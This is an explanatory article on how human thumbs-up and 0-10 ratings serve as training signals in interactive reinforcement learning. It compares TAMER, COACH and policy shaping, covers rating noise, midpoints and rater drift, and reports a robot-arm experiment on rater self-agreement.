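# Thumbs and rating scales as training signals for learning agents

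## How a person's rating becomes a training signal

In the family of methods called interactive reinforcement learning, a person judges the behaviour of a robot or software agent while it learns, and the judgements change what it does. The person gives only evaluative feedback, meaning a judgement of how good the observed behaviour was, usually through a pair of buttons or a scale. They don't program the agent, demonstrate the task or give orders. Researchers have used these methods to teach agents to play Tetris and to follow a ball across a room, and training chatbots on human judgements extends the same idea.

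Yu, Aronson and colleagues (2023), in *From “Thumbs Up” to “10 out of 10”*, built a task in which a real robot arm has to reach a green button and press it. The arm can move its gripper left, right, forward, backward or down, four or five centimetres at a time. One group of people watched three-second clips of single moves and rated each move "good" or "bad", while a separate group rated moves on a scale from 0 to 10. If one person had rated the same clips in both formats, two moves rated "good" might have got a 7 and a 6, and a move rated "bad" might have got a 2.

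The thumbs are binary feedback, which has two values, and the 0 to 10 scale is scalar feedback, a number or level on a scale with more than two. Two other formats come up often. A one-sided reaction registers only approval or only disapproval, like a heart button under a message. *Interactively Shaping Agents via Human Reinforcement* (Knox and Stone, 2009) describes the machine version of clicker training, where the trainer clicks for good behaviour and has no signal for bad. A missing click is therefore ambiguous, since it could mean that the behaviour was bad, that it was fine, or that the trainer wasn't paying attention. A pairwise preference is a judgement of which of two behaviours is better, with no grade for either.

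### The basic terms

In reinforcement learning, an agent learns by trial and error from a numerical signal. At each step the agent is in some *state*, a description of its situation. For the arm, this is the positions of the gripper and the button, which Yu and colleagues divided into 700 states. The agent picks an *action*, here one of the five moves, and then receives a *reward*, a single number. It learns by changing its *policy*, the rule that sets how likely it is to pick each action in each state.

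Normally a programmer writes the reward rule in advance. Yu and colleagues did this when they first trained the arm whose clips people later judged: 0.4 to 0.5 points for a move towards the button, the same amount off for a move away, 1 point off for going down in the wrong place, and 10 points for pressing the button. The agent tries to maximise the *return*, which is the sum of all the rewards still to come, with later ones counting for less:

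G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + γ³r₃ + …

The *discount factor* γ is a number between 0 and 1 that sets how much the agent values later reward relative to immediate reward. Suppose the arm makes four moves towards the button at 0.5 points each and then presses it for 10 points. With γ = 0.9, the return is 0.5 + 0.45 + 0.405 + 0.3645 + 6.561, about 8.3, and most of that comes from the button press four moves away. With γ = 0, the return is just the 0.5 from the first move. An agent with γ = 0 is usually called *myopic*.

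The *value* of a state, V(s), is the return the agent can expect from that state if it carries on with its present policy. The *action value*, Q(s,a), is the return it can expect if it first takes action a and then carries on as before. The difference between them is the *advantage*:

A(s,a) = Q(s,a) − V(s)

An action's advantage is relative to the agent's current behavior, so it can change even when the action's value doesn't. Suppose moving forward is worth 8, moving back is worth 6, and the agent does each half the time. Then V is 7, and the advantage is +1 for forward and −1 for back. If the agent learns to go forward every time and the two action values stay the same, V rises to 8 and the advantage of going forward falls to 0.

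When a person supplies the numbers, it is not obvious whether a 7 is a reward, an action value or an advantage. *A Survey on Interactive Reinforcement Learning* (Arzate Cruz and Igarashi, 2021) sorts existing methods by the part of the learning algorithm that the feedback goes into: the reward function, the policy, the exploration process or the value function. Three algorithms show how much the choice matters.

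### TAMER: predict the rating

TAMER, short for Training an Agent Manually via Evaluative Reinforcement, treats the rating as a thing to predict. Knox and Stone (2008), in *TAMER*, give the agent a model, Ĥ(s,a), of the rating that the person would give to each action in each state. When a real rating h arrives, the algorithm compares it with the prediction and adjusts the model:

error = h − Ĥ(s,a)

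wᵢ ← wᵢ + α × error × fᵢ

Here the fᵢ are numbers that describe the action and its setting, the wᵢ are the model's weights on them, and α is a small step size. The agent takes the action with the highest predicted rating. *Framing Reinforcement Learning from Human Reward* (Knox and Stone, 2014) describes TAMER as a myopic method, with γ = 0, because the agent does not add up future ratings.

Knox and Stone have a decent argument that TAMER doesn't need to calculate the long-term consequences of an action, because the person's rating already takes them into account. For example, someone who sees the gripper swing away from the button to get round an obstacle will approve of the detour. If people instead rate only the immediate movement, TAMER will learn a short-sighted policy.

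Nine people trained TAMER agents to play Tetris by pressing one key for good and another for bad. By the third game, the agents cleared about 66 lines on average, while the self-taught programs that Knox and Stone list for comparison cleared five or fewer. After thousands of games, the best of those programs cleared hundreds of thousands of lines, far more than TAMER ever did.

### COACH: treat the rating as an advantage

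MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues (2017), in *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback*, start from a different guess about what people mean. On their account, praise is a comment that the agent just did better than it usually does, and blame that it did worse. That is roughly the advantage. A standard class of algorithms, the policy-gradient methods, already adjusts the policy in proportion to an estimated advantage, so their algorithm COACH (Convergent Actor-Critic by Humans) removes the estimate and puts the person's feedback f in its place:

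Δθ = α × f × ∇π(s,a) / π(s,a)

Here θ denotes the policy's adjustable parameters, π(s,a) is the probability of the action the agent took, and ∇π(s,a) is the direction of change in θ that raises that probability fastest. Positive feedback makes the action more likely and negative feedback makes it less likely. The size of f sets the size of the step. Dividing by π(s,a) corrects for the agent taking high-probability actions more often.

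If the feedback equals the advantage on average, this procedure converges to a local optimum, a policy that no small change improves. *Convergence of a Human-in-the-Loop Policy-Gradient Algorithm With Eligibility Trace* (2021) proves convergence for a variant that also applies feedback to earlier actions. A thumbs-up or thumbs-down can't convey the size of the advantage, however. In the neural-network version of COACH in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* (2019), f can only be −1, 0 or 1, so the person controls the direction of each step but not its length.

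MacGlashan and colleagues constructed a case where TAMER and COACH respond to the same reward in opposite ways. Using TAMER, they taught a small wheeled robot to stay still when it saw a ball, giving many quick rewards that added up to a large number. Then they taught it to drive forward when it saw a cylinder. With both objects in view, the robot correctly stayed still. The trainer rewarded it once for this, and it drove off. One reward was much less than the model had predicted, so the update lowered the score for staying until driving forward scored higher. Under COACH, any positive feedback for staying makes staying more likely. One of the authors was the trainer in this demonstration, which had no control group, but the mechanism follows directly from the two update rules.

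Both methods also have to match each rating to an action. This is simple in the arm example, where each clip shows one action, but a robot that makes a decision every 33 milliseconds will have taken several more actions by the time a person reacts, which takes roughly 0.2 to 0.8 seconds. TAMER can spread a rating over the actions in a recent window of time. COACH assigns it to the action taken a fixed number of steps earlier, which is six steps (about 0.2 seconds) on the wheeled robot.

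### Policy shaping: treat the rating as a fallible label

The third approach avoids converting the person's judgement into reward points. In *Policy Shaping*, Griffith, Subramanian and colleagues point out that somebody has to choose how many points each thumb is worth, and that the right number depends on how reliable the person is. They tested an older method that does convert thumbs into points, using a simulated teacher on a small Pac-Man board. Making each thumb worth 1,000 points helped when the teacher was right 80 per cent of the time, but left the agent worse off than with no teacher when the teacher was right only 55 per cent of the time.

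Policy shaping treats each thumb as a vote, possibly mistaken, on whether the action was right. Let C be the rater's consistency, the probability that any one vote is correct, and let d be the number of approvals minus the number of disapprovals for that action in that state. Then

P(action is right) = C^d / (C^d + (1 − C)^d)

This is Bayes' rule with a prior probability of one half, which applies before any votes, when d is 0. Each approval multiplies the odds by C/(1 − C), and each disapproval divides them by the same amount. C is 1 for a rater who is never wrong and 0.5 for one who is guessing, whose votes leave the probability at one half. Cederborg, Grover and colleagues (2015) set C to 0.7 in *Policy Shaping With Human Teachers*, so one net approval gives a probability of 0.70, two give 0.84 and three give 0.93.

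The agent usually also learns its own action probabilities from ordinary rewards. The algorithm multiplies these by the probabilities from the votes, then rescales the results to add up to one. When there are few votes or C is low, the probabilities learned from rewards mostly determine the result.

The method's weakness is its assumption that votes are independent. Cederborg and colleagues concede that a person who misjudges a move once will probably misjudge it again, in which case three approvals justify less than 0.93 confidence in the move. The method still helped a Pac-Man learner trained with critiques from 26 volunteers. The learner averaged 462 points on one board over its training, compared with 426 without a teacher.

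### The same three ratings in each algorithm

Suppose the gripper is in one spot and has only three possible moves. The person rates forward 7, left 6 and back 2, or gives thumbs up to forward and left and thumbs down to back. The table shows how each algorithm uses this feedback. TAMER has a separate prediction for each move, all starting at 0, and a step size of 0.5. COACH starts with a one-in-three chance of each move and has a step size of 0.1. Each COACH figure is the new chance of that move after the arm has made it once and received its rating. C is 0.7.

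| | Forward | Left | Back |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rating out of 10 | 7 | 6 | 2 |
| Rating minus 5 | +2 | +1 | −3 |
| Thumb | +1 | +1 | −1 |
| TAMER prediction, from raw rating | 3.5 | 3.0 | 1.0 |
| TAMER prediction, from rating minus 5 | 1.0 | 0.5 | −1.5 |
| TAMER prediction, from thumb | 0.5 | 0.5 | −0.5 |
| COACH chance, from raw rating | 50% | 48% | 38% |
| COACH chance, from rating minus 5 | 38% | 36% | 27% |
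| COACH chance, from thumb | 36% | 36% | 31% |
| Policy shaping, from thumb | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.30 |
| Policy shaping, any rating above 0 counted as approval | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.70 |

No algorithm can tell forward from left using thumbs, but TAMER and COACH can using numbers. Policy shaping can't use the difference between a 7 and a 6 because its formula doesn't include the size of a rating. Using the shifted ratings as d would count a 7 as two independent approvals, when the person gave only one.

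Training on raw ratings can have the opposite effect from what the person intended. With COACH, the person rated the arm's move back 2 out of 10 to show strong disapproval, but the arm became more likely to repeat the move.

### Why the sign matters

COACH raises the probability of any action that gets a positive rating, even a bad one. Over many tries this error averages out, because forward gets a larger increase than back and the probabilities must add up to one. MacGlashan and colleagues' condition for convergence allows the feedback to contain any offset that is the same for every action in a given state. In the example, the raw and shifted ratings produce the same average step. But the arm learns from one rating at a time, so an early run of bad moves, each with a small positive rating, makes further bad moves more likely.

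Chung, Thomas and colleagues (2020), in *Beyond variance reduction*, studied this effect with an agent that chooses between two actions with rewards of 1 and 0. The algorithm subtracts a fixed number, the *baseline*, from every reward. They set the baseline to −1, so the agent in effect received 2 and 1, both positive. They ran 100 trials at each of three step sizes, and the agent got stuck on the worse action in 5, 14 and 22 per cent of them. They also proved that with any negative baseline the agent has some chance of choosing the worse action forever. The proof is for the natural policy gradient, a relative of COACH's rule that rescales its steps. They have a convergence result on the same problem for the plain gradient, which is closer to COACH's rule, so COACH would probably be delayed here rather than permanently stuck.

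All-positive ratings cause a different problem for TAMER because they can keep the arm from trying every move. Shifting every rating by 5 doesn't change which one is highest, so if the arm has tried all three moves, it will pick forward either way. But suppose it moves back first and receives a 2. Its prediction for back is now 1, and its predictions for the other two moves are still 0, so the next time it is in that spot it moves back again, receives another 2, and never tries forward. If the ratings are shifted down by 5, the 2 becomes −3, the prediction for back drops to −1.5, and the arm tries a different move next time.

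Knox and Stone relied on this. They found that always taking the action with the highest predicted rating explored well enough in their tasks, because a good trainer keeps punishing an unwanted action until another has a higher prediction. Without punishment, the agent loses this exploration, which is probably why TAMER performs poorly on a scale without negative values, as Yu and colleagues remark. A designer could get the same effect as the subtraction by starting every prediction at 5, because the effect depends on where the ratings sit relative to the agent's starting guess.

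TAMER skips the update when h is 0, because the trainer may have stopped paying attention. On an unshifted 0 to 10 scale, this rule discards the harshest rating a person can give.

A one-sided reaction has the same problem. If the only button is a heart and the algorithm ignores silence, every signal is positive, and TAMER will settle on the first action that earns a heart. The algorithm could instead count silence as disapproval, but this is risky with real people. The volunteers in Cederborg and colleagues' study were silent about 30 per cent of the time, even though they had buttons for both approval and disapproval.

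An offset in the ratings does more damage when the algorithm treats them as ordinary reward and maximises the return, because the offset accumulates. In a task with no end, an extra 5 points at every step adds 5/(1 − γ) to the value of every state, which is 500 when γ = 0.99, and the agent has to detect differences of a few points on top of that. *Reward Centering* (2024) reports that standard methods do much worse when all rewards shift by a constant, and that subtracting a running average of the rewards makes the methods immune to the shift. *An Empirical Study of Deep Reinforcement Learning in Continuing Tasks* (2025) confirms that this works for large offsets in deep-learning agents. In a task that does end, positive ratings can also reward the agent for never finishing.

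### Choosing the midpoint

The obvious fix is to subtract 5 from each rating, which assumes that the person means 5 as neutral. A generous rater who never goes below 5 will still produce only positive or zero rewards, and a severe rater who never goes above 4 will produce only negative ones.

Yu and colleagues tried three simple ways to divide the scale, which can treat the same rating differently. Subtracting 5 turns a rating of 5 into 0, which TAMER ignores. Their midpoint classifier labels ratings above 5 positive and all others negative, so a 5 becomes a thumbs down. Their sliding-window classifier compares each rating with the average of recent ones (they used a window of 20), so a 6 counts as approval if that average is 5 and disapproval if it is 7.

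The correct midpoint can also change as the arm's behavior changes. Suppose the ratings are action values, with 7 for forward, 6 for left and 2 for a third move. If the arm makes each move equally often, the average value V is 5, and subtracting it gives advantages of +2, +1 and −3. If the arm later moves left every time, V becomes 6. Left then has an advantage of 0 and forward has +1, so the feedback should stop encouraging left. With a midpoint fixed at 5, left would still receive +1 each time.

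Chung and colleagues found this failure in a very similar problem, with three actions whose rewards were 1, 0.7 and 0. The baseline that minimised the noise in the updates could fall below 0.7. When it did, each time the agent took the second-best action it became more likely to take that action again, and some runs never switched to the best one. When they subtracted the current value of the policy instead, the runs reached the best action, though sometimes slowly. People may already make some of this adjustment without being asked, since there is evidence that their ratings depend on the learner's current skill. If so, a designer who also subtracts a moving average is correcting for something that the rater has already partly corrected.

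Binary buttons leave the person to decide where "good" begins, which is a large part of why early work mostly used them. Yu and colleagues say researchers favored binary signals because they separate easily into positive and negative, and because limiting people to two options can reduce noise. TAMER and COACH can both take numbers in principle, but researchers mostly tested them with two or three values. In MacGlashan and colleagues' robot work, the trainer could give +1, +4 or −1. *DQN-TAMER* (2018) describes Deep TAMER, the neural-network version of TAMER, as estimating binary feedback for each action.

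Early systems with only two buttons could still record how strongly a trainer approved or disapproved, though. MacGlashan and colleagues describe a scheme, which they credit to TAMER, that adds several presses in quick succession into one larger number. The trainer of the ball-watching robot expressed strong approval this way, by pressing one key repeatedly.

### Reward models

TAMER's Ĥ is an early example of a reward model, a model trained to predict the judgement a person would give and used in that person's place during training. Language-model developers use reward models on a much larger scale in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People judge a sample of outputs, developers fit a reward model to those judgements, and a reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts the language model to produce outputs that the reward model scores highly. *Mapping out the Space of Human Feedback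 for Reinforcement Learning* (Metz, Lindner and colleagues, 2024) describes a general form in which the agent maximises the discounted sum of predicted rewards, whereas a TAMER agent maximises only the next predicted reward.

The judgements are usually pairwise preferences. Metz and colleagues note that these have become so common that many people take the "feedback" in RLHF to mean preferences and nothing else. A typical reward model gives each of two answers a score, r(A) and r(B), and predicts the person's choice from the gap between them:

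P(person prefers A) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B)))

If answer A scores 7 and answer B scores 6, the model predicts that the person will prefer A about 73 per cent of the time. Scores of 12 and 11 give the same prediction, because the formula uses only the difference. The person therefore never has to decide what counts as neutral, and the designer doesn't have to at this stage. The drawback is that a comparison doesn't show whether both answers are good or both are bad.

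## What a thumb and a number can each convey in theory

One thumb for each move can't separate forward from left, but many thumbs can, because people aren't perfectly consistent and the worse move will collect more thumbs down. A simple model shows how. Suppose each move has a quality q between 0 and 1, and the person perceives it with some error:

x = q + ε

The error ε differs from one viewing to the next. It follows a normal distribution (a bell curve) around 0, and its standard deviation σ is the amount of *noise*. A person with two buttons approves when x is above some threshold τ, which happens with probability

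P(thumbs up) = Φ((q − τ) / σ)

Here Φ(z) is the share of a bell curve that lies below the point z standard deviations above its centre. On a 0 to 10 scale, the person stretches x by a factor a, shifts it by b and rounds the result:

rating = round(a × x + b), limited to 0–10

Someone who spreads ratings evenly over the whole scale has a = 10 and b = 0. A generous rater has a larger b, and someone who gives nearly everything a 6 or a 7 has a smaller a.

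*Learning Reward Functions from Scale Feedback* (Wilde, Bıyık and colleagues, 2021) uses a similar model for a slider that shows how strongly a person prefers one robot path to another. The model also has normal noise, a maximum reading and rounding to the nearest notch. With the widest notches, the slider has only three positions: one path, the other, or neither. In models like these, a coarse format is a fine one with more rounding, though people may not work that way.

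### Order and distance

Stevens (1946), in *On the Theory of Scales of Measurement*, separated scales by what their numbers mean. On an *ordinal* scale, such as mineral hardness, the numbers give only the order, so any relabelling that keeps the order works equally well. On an *interval* scale, such as temperature in Celsius, equal differences also stand for equal amounts. Only relabellings of the form ax + b, like the conversion to Fahrenheit, preserve this.

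Apart from the rounding, the rating formula above assumes an interval scale, but real ratings may be only ordinal. Yu and colleagues point out that a person may not see the step from 3 to 5 as the same size as the step from 5 to 7. A 0 to 10 scale has ten thresholds between adjacent levels, and a person may space them unevenly. Taylor, Rousselet and colleagues (2022), in *Rating norms should be calculated from cumulative link mixed effects models*, simulated five ways of spacing the thresholds on a five-point scale. The same perceived value was rated 3, 4 or 5, depending on the spacing.

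If the steps on a rating scale are uneven, average ratings can put moves in the wrong order of quality. Suppose that for one person 3, 5 and 8 stand for qualities of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.65. One move always gets a 5. Another gets a 3 half the time and an 8 half the time, so its average rating is higher (5.5) but its average quality is lower (0.425). Liddell and Kruschke (2018) demonstrate such reversals in *Analyzing ordinal data with metric models*, and show that averaging over several ratings doesn't cure them. In a two-film example on Kruschke's blog, Doing Bayesian Data Analysis (2018), treating the ratings as evenly spaced numbers puts one film clearly ahead, while estimating the thresholds between ratings puts the other clearly ahead and fits the data much better.

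But these reversals happen only when perceived quality varies more for some items than for others. If the spread is the same for every move and the person keeps the same thresholds, the better move gets the higher average rating, however uneven the steps are. Uneven steps are therefore a smaller problem for TAMER, which only has to find the highest-rated move, than for an algorithm that adds ratings up over time and treats a 3 and a 7 as equal to two 5s. Stevens thought averaging ordinal numbers was, strictly speaking, improper but often led to useful results.

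Thumbs have a worse version of the same problem, because they show how often a move is good enough but not by how much. With a threshold of 0.5 and noise of 0.2, a move with a steady quality of 0.6 gets a thumbs up 69 per cent of the time. A move that alternates between 1.0 and 0.4 has a higher average quality, 0.7, but gets a thumbs up only 65 per cent of the time.

### Information per response

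A *bit* is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely. A thumb can therefore carry at most 1 bit, and a rating with eleven levels at most log₂(11), about 3.5 bits. To reach these limits, a person would have to use every option equally often and never make an error.

The limit is lower when a person gives some answers more often than others. A person who approves of 90 per cent of moves conveys at most 0.47 bits per thumb, and a person who only ever gives 7, 8 or 9 conveys at most 1.58 bits per rating. *Two is better than one* (Shan, Sun and Wang, 2026) cites a finding that eBay sellers have 99.3 per cent positive ratings on average. At that rate, a thumb conveys at most 0.06 bits.

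Noise lowers the information further, because some of the variation in the responses comes from the person's errors and not from the moves. *Mutual information* measures what is left:

I = H(response) − H(response | move)

The first term is the uncertainty about the response before the move is known, and the second is the uncertainty that remains afterwards. Suppose the arm makes three moves equally often, with qualities of 0.7, 0.6 and 0.2, and the threshold and noise are again 0.5 and 0.2. A thumb then carries about 0.37 bits of information about which move the person saw, and a rating carries about 0.52 bits. Identifying the move with certainty would take 1.58 bits. The limits differ by a factor of 3.5, but with this much noise a rating carries only 1.4 times as much information as a thumb.

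Kluver, Nguyen and colleagues (2012), in *How Many Bits Per Rating*, estimated the same quantity for real film ratings. Nobody can observe a person's preference directly, so they compared pairs of ratings that the same person gave the same film. If the two ratings are linked only through the preference, the information they share can't exceed the information either one carries about it. This gave at least 0.42 bits per rating on a two-point scale, 0.83 on a six-point scale and 0.81 on a ten-point scale. The estimated minimum roughly doubled from two levels to six but didn't increase from six to ten.

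Ratings on longer scales take more time, but the ten-point scale still conveyed more information per second, at 0.19 bits against 0.11. This comparison is rough because Kluver and colleagues took the timings from one earlier study and the repeated ratings from another.

### How many thumbs replace a rating

In the same example, the person gives thumbs up to forward (0.7) about 84 per cent of the time, to left (0.6) about 69 per cent and to back (0.2) about 7 per cent. Running the formula backwards recovers how far each move is from the threshold, in units of noise:

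(q − τ) / σ = Φ⁻¹(thumbs-up rate)

This gives 1, 0.5 and −1.5, so the gap between left and back is four times the gap between forward and left. Many noisy thumbs together produce an interval scale if the noise is normally distributed and the same for every move.

TAMER benefits without any such calculation. If a thumb counts as +1 or −1, TAMER's predictions settle around 0.68 for forward, 0.38 for left and −0.87 for back. Policy shaping doesn't benefit, because it only estimates how likely each move is to be right. After 20 thumbs each, forward will have about 14 net approvals and left about 8, and with C at 0.7 the formula gives both moves a probability above 0.99.

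It takes a lot of thumbs to separate forward from left reliably. Suppose a researcher wants to test whether they differ, with a 5 per cent chance of a false alarm if they don't and an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference if they do. For thumbs-up rates p₁ and p₂, the usual approximation for the number of thumbs per move is

n = 7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

which comes to about 121. The matching formula for ratings is

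n = 7.85 × 2σ² / (q₁ − q₂)²

which comes to about 63. Rounding to eleven levels and cutting off perceptions beyond the ends of the scale add only one or two to this. These numbers are an illustration, calculated from assumed qualities and noise, and not data from real raters.

The scale can lose its advantage if choosing among eleven levels makes people less consistent. If the noise in their thumbs stays at 0.2, thumbs need fewer responses once the total noise in their ratings is more than about 40 per cent higher, or above about 0.28.

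There is good evidence that noise can depend on the response format. In *When is it Better to Compare than to Score?*, Shah, Parekh and colleagues (2014) gave seven tasks to 100 people each. They randomly assigned each person either to give numbers or to pick the larger of two items, then converted the numbers into comparisons. If people compared items by first working out a number for each, the converted answers should have been about as good as the direct ones. They were worse in all seven tasks. For distances between cities, 46 per cent of the converted answers were wrong, against 17 per cent of the direct ones. People also took longer to give numbers (a median of 305 seconds against 84 for that task). A simple response therefore isn't always a rounded-off version of a detailed one. But the study doesn't show that thumbs are less noisy than ratings, because both require a person to judge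 an item against a standard.

The differences between scales of different lengths look smaller. Preston and Colman (2000), in *Optimal number of response categories in rating scales*, had 149 people, mostly students, rate a shop or restaurant on scales with 2 to 11 levels and on one with 101. Most of them repeated the ratings one to three weeks later. The correlation between the two occasions was 0.88 with two levels, 0.94 with eight or nine, 0.92 with eleven and 0.90 with 101. Coarse scales tend to produce lower correlations even when people answer just as carefully, so the low figure for two levels doesn't prove that those ratings were noisier. Still, the results show no sign that eleven levels overwhelmed people. Participants also rated how well each scale let them express their feelings, and gave the two-level scale 18 out of 100 and the ten-level scale 76.

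### Where the threshold sits

The figure of 121 thumbs also depends on the threshold. A threshold of 0.65, halfway between forward and left, requires about 97 thumbs per move. A lenient threshold of 0.3 requires about 340, because both moves nearly always get approval.

A more consistent rater can make thumbs less informative. If noise falls from 0.2 to 0.05 and the threshold stays at 0.5, separating the two moves takes only about four scale ratings per move, but the number of thumbs needed rises to about 340. With no noise, both moves always get a thumbs up, so no number of thumbs can separate them.

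Shan and colleagues propose giving raters different thresholds by asking them different questions. For example, a designer could ask half the users whether an experience was above average and the other half whether it was the best they had ever had. Shan and colleagues prove that replacing a single question with a suitable pair, one lenient and one strict, always improves the ranking of items, unless the original question already divides items perfectly at one point or gets the same approval rate for every item.

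In their model, evenly spaced thresholds work best when all pairs of items matter equally. Suppose nine raters have thresholds of 0.1, 0.2 and so on up to 0.9, and approve of anything that reaches their threshold. Forward then gets seven thumbs up, left gets six and back gets two. A single error-free person would have given the same numbers on the scale, because a rating is equivalent to a set of thumbs with different thresholds. The result assumes that a designer can set thresholds exactly and that raters apply them without error, so real gains would be smaller.

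### When the rater's standards change

Suppose the person becomes stricter partway through training, so that a move has to be 0.15 better to earn the same response. On the scale, every rating falls by about 1.5 points, except those near 0, which have less room to fall. Forward's average drops from 7 to 5.5 and left's from 6 to 4.5. The order is still correct if the person rated both moves in the same period. But if they rated left before the change and forward after it, the averages are 6 and 5.5, and left wrongly ranks higher.

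With thumbs, the threshold rises from 0.5 to 0.65. Without noise, only moves that fall between the two thresholds change from thumbs up to thumbs down, so left changes while forward and back stay the same. With noise, the approval rate falls for all three moves, from 84 to 60 per cent for forward, from 69 to 40 for left and from 7 to 1 for back. This can also reverse the order of the moves, since left's early rate of 69 per cent is higher than forward's late rate of 60.

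The number of thumbs that flip depends on the agent's current behaviour. Suppose that early in training it makes 100 moves with qualities spread evenly from 0 to 1. Without noise, the change in standards flips the thumbs on 15 of them. After the agent improves, its 100 moves have qualities between 0.5 and 0.7, and the same change flips 75. Ratings on the scale shift by about 1.5 points in both cases. A change in standards therefore flips few thumbs while behaviour is varied, but many when most of it is close to the person's threshold. An improving agent will probably spend a lot of time near that threshold, especially if people adjust their standards to what it can currently do.

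Not all of the flips are harmful. Before the change, every move by the improved agent got a thumbs up, so the thumbs didn't show which moves were better. Afterwards, only the best 25 got one. The harm comes when an algorithm combines thumbs from before and after the change as if they meant the same thing.

An algorithm can't tell a stricter person from a worse agent by ratings alone, because each rating reflects only the difference between the agent's quality and the person's standard. If both rise by 0.15, the ratings don't change. To find out which has changed, a researcher can show people the same behaviour again, as Yu and colleagues did; most of their raters gave a different average rating the second time. Comparing two moves side by side avoids the problem, since the person judges both by the same standard.

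### What per-rater correction can repair

People also differ from each other in how they use a scale. The usual correction is to subtract each person's average rating and divide by the standard deviation of their ratings:

corrected rating = (rating − rater's mean) / rater's standard deviation

The table applies this to five imaginary people who rate the same three moves.

| Rater | Forward, left, back | Corrected ratings |
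|---|---|---|
| Original | 7, 6, 2 | 0.93, 0.46, −1.39 |
| More generous | 9, 8, 4 | 0.93, 0.46, −1.39 |
| Uses a wider range | 10, 8, 0 | 0.93, 0.46, −1.39 |
| Uses only the ends | 10, 10, 0 | 0.71, 0.71, −1.41 |
| Prefers left | 6, 7, 2 | 0.46, 0.93, −1.39 |

The correction fully removes differences in a and b, the stretch and shift in the rating formula. It can't recover the difference between forward and left for someone who gave both a 10. It also preserves real disagreement about which move is better, which is usually what a designer wants.

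The person who uses only the ends has what psychologists call a *response style*, a habit of using the scale in a certain way whatever the question. Schoonees, van de Velden and Groenen (2015), in *Constrained Dual Scaling for Detecting Response Styles in Categorical Data*, define it as a curved relation between opinion and rating that preserves order, so a straight-line relation doesn't count. They describe four kinds: favouring high ratings, low ratings, the middle or the ends. Subtracting a mean and dividing by a standard deviation is a straight-line correction, so it can't remove the curve.

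Response styles are common. *Psychometric benefits of self-chosen rating scales over given rating scales* sorted people by how they used a four-point scale and found that 58 per cent spaced the levels evenly, while 30 per cent favoured the two ends. Researchers often worry about the opposite habit, *end-point avoidance*, in which people keep away from the highest and lowest levels, but it doesn't always appear. *Perceiving material qualities from moving contours* checked for it in ratings of animated materials and found that the ratings clustered at the extremes.

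Thumbs remove some of these differences, because two buttons have no middle to favour and no ends to avoid. People who tend to give high ratings still have a low threshold for giving a thumbs up. In principle, a designer could correct for that too by converting each person's approval rates with Φ⁻¹ and then subtracting that person's average. This needs many thumbs from each person for each move, and it fails for any move that a person always approves of.

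A correction based on a whole session can't fix a change in the person's standards during it. If they rate one point higher in the second half, subtracting the session average leaves ratings half a point too low in the first half and half a point too high in the second. Such a correction is better suited to response styles, because they tend to be stable over time, according to research reviewed in *What If Applicants Fake Their Responses?*

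The correction can even erase real improvement. If one person sees only a clumsy early version of the agent and another sees only a skilled later one, centring gives both versions an average of zero. It is also unreliable with few ratings. When someone's ratings have a standard deviation of 2 points, an average of four of them is uncertain by about 1 point, as large as the gap between forward and left. Wang and Shah (2018), in *Your 2 is My 1, Your 3 is My 9*, quote the programme chair of a 2012 machine learning conference, who had tried normalising reviewers' scores and generally found it "significantly harmful".

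Wang and Shah prove that even without a trustworthy correction, each person's ratings can contain useful information beyond their order, contrary to what many researchers have concluded. Still, always picking the higher score can do no better than a coin toss. Suppose a lenient reviewer would give the better of two papers a 9 and the worse one an 8, while a severe reviewer would give them 3 and 1. Each reviewer gets one paper at random. If the lenient reviewer gets the better paper, it scores 8 points higher than the other paper; otherwise, it scores 5 points lower. Picking the higher score is therefore right half the time.

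However, if each reviewer would score the better paper higher, that paper's lead in one assignment is larger than any deficit in the other. A rule that picks the higher-scoring paper with a probability that rises with the gap between the scores therefore beats a coin toss, however badly calibrated the reviewers are. The advantage can be tiny. With one of the formulas that Wang and Shah suggest, the rule is right about 51 per cent of the time in this example.

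## A direct experiment: thumbs against a 0-10 scale

Yu and colleagues used the button-pressing arm to measure how noisy people's ratings are with two buttons and with eleven levels, which can't be determined from theory. They recruited 90 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay, and assigned 45 to each format.

Everyone watched 200 clips in the same order. The first 100 followed the arm through six attempts at the button, three successful and three failed. The second 100 were the same clips again, so any difference between a person's first and second answers to a clip had to come from the person. Nobody told the participants about the repeat, and three robotics researchers who tried the study beforehand didn't notice it.

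Yu and colleagues tried not to bias the comparison. Their introductory video showed a human pressing the button, to avoid setting expectations about how well a robot should do. They also left negative numbers off the scale, because these would have encouraged people to sort moves into good and bad, which they wanted an algorithm to do later. They accepted fairly ordinary workers, with at least 50 approved tasks and a 95 per cent approval rate, so some of the inconsistency they found may be due to inattention.

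### How often people agreed with themselves

Self-agreement is the share of clips to which a person gave the same answer both times. It averaged 76.3 per cent with thumbs. With the 0-10 scale, it averaged 25.2 per cent for exact matches, 58.2 per cent when a difference of one point was allowed, and 77.7 per cent when two points were allowed. The first two figures are significantly lower than the thumbs figure, but the third doesn't differ significantly from it (p = 0.775). Yu and colleagues concluded that the difference between the formats vanishes if small mismatches are allowed.

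These figures imply that about 25 per cent of ratings stayed the same, 33 per cent moved by one point, 20 per cent by two, and 22 per cent by three or more. The last share is surprisingly large for such a simple task. If the errors followed a bell curve, the figures would imply noise of between 1.1 and 1.5 points per rating. The estimate is lowest when calculated from exact matches and highest from the share of ratings that moved by two points or less, so large jumps were more common than a bell curve predicts. A few careless raters could produce that pattern.

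The worked examples above used noise of 0.2 on a quality scale from 0 to 1, which corresponds to 2 points for someone who uses the whole 0-10 scale. These raters' errors were a little smaller than that. But for someone who rates every move within a five-point range, an error of 1.3 points is equivalent to noise of 0.26.

For thumbs, self-agreement gives an estimate of C, the consistency that policy shaping needs to know. A person gives the same answer twice by being right both times or wrong both times:

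self-agreement = C² + (1 − C)²

Setting self-agreement to 0.763 gives C ≈ 0.86. Cederborg and colleagues' setting of 0.7 would imply self-agreement of only 58 per cent, so it looks cautious for these raters.

The estimate assumes the two errors are independent. If someone misreads the camera angle and approves the same bad move twice, the formula counts that as consistency. Such mistakes would make the true C lower than 0.86, and a single repeat of each clip can't show how common they were.

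### How much agreement chance would produce

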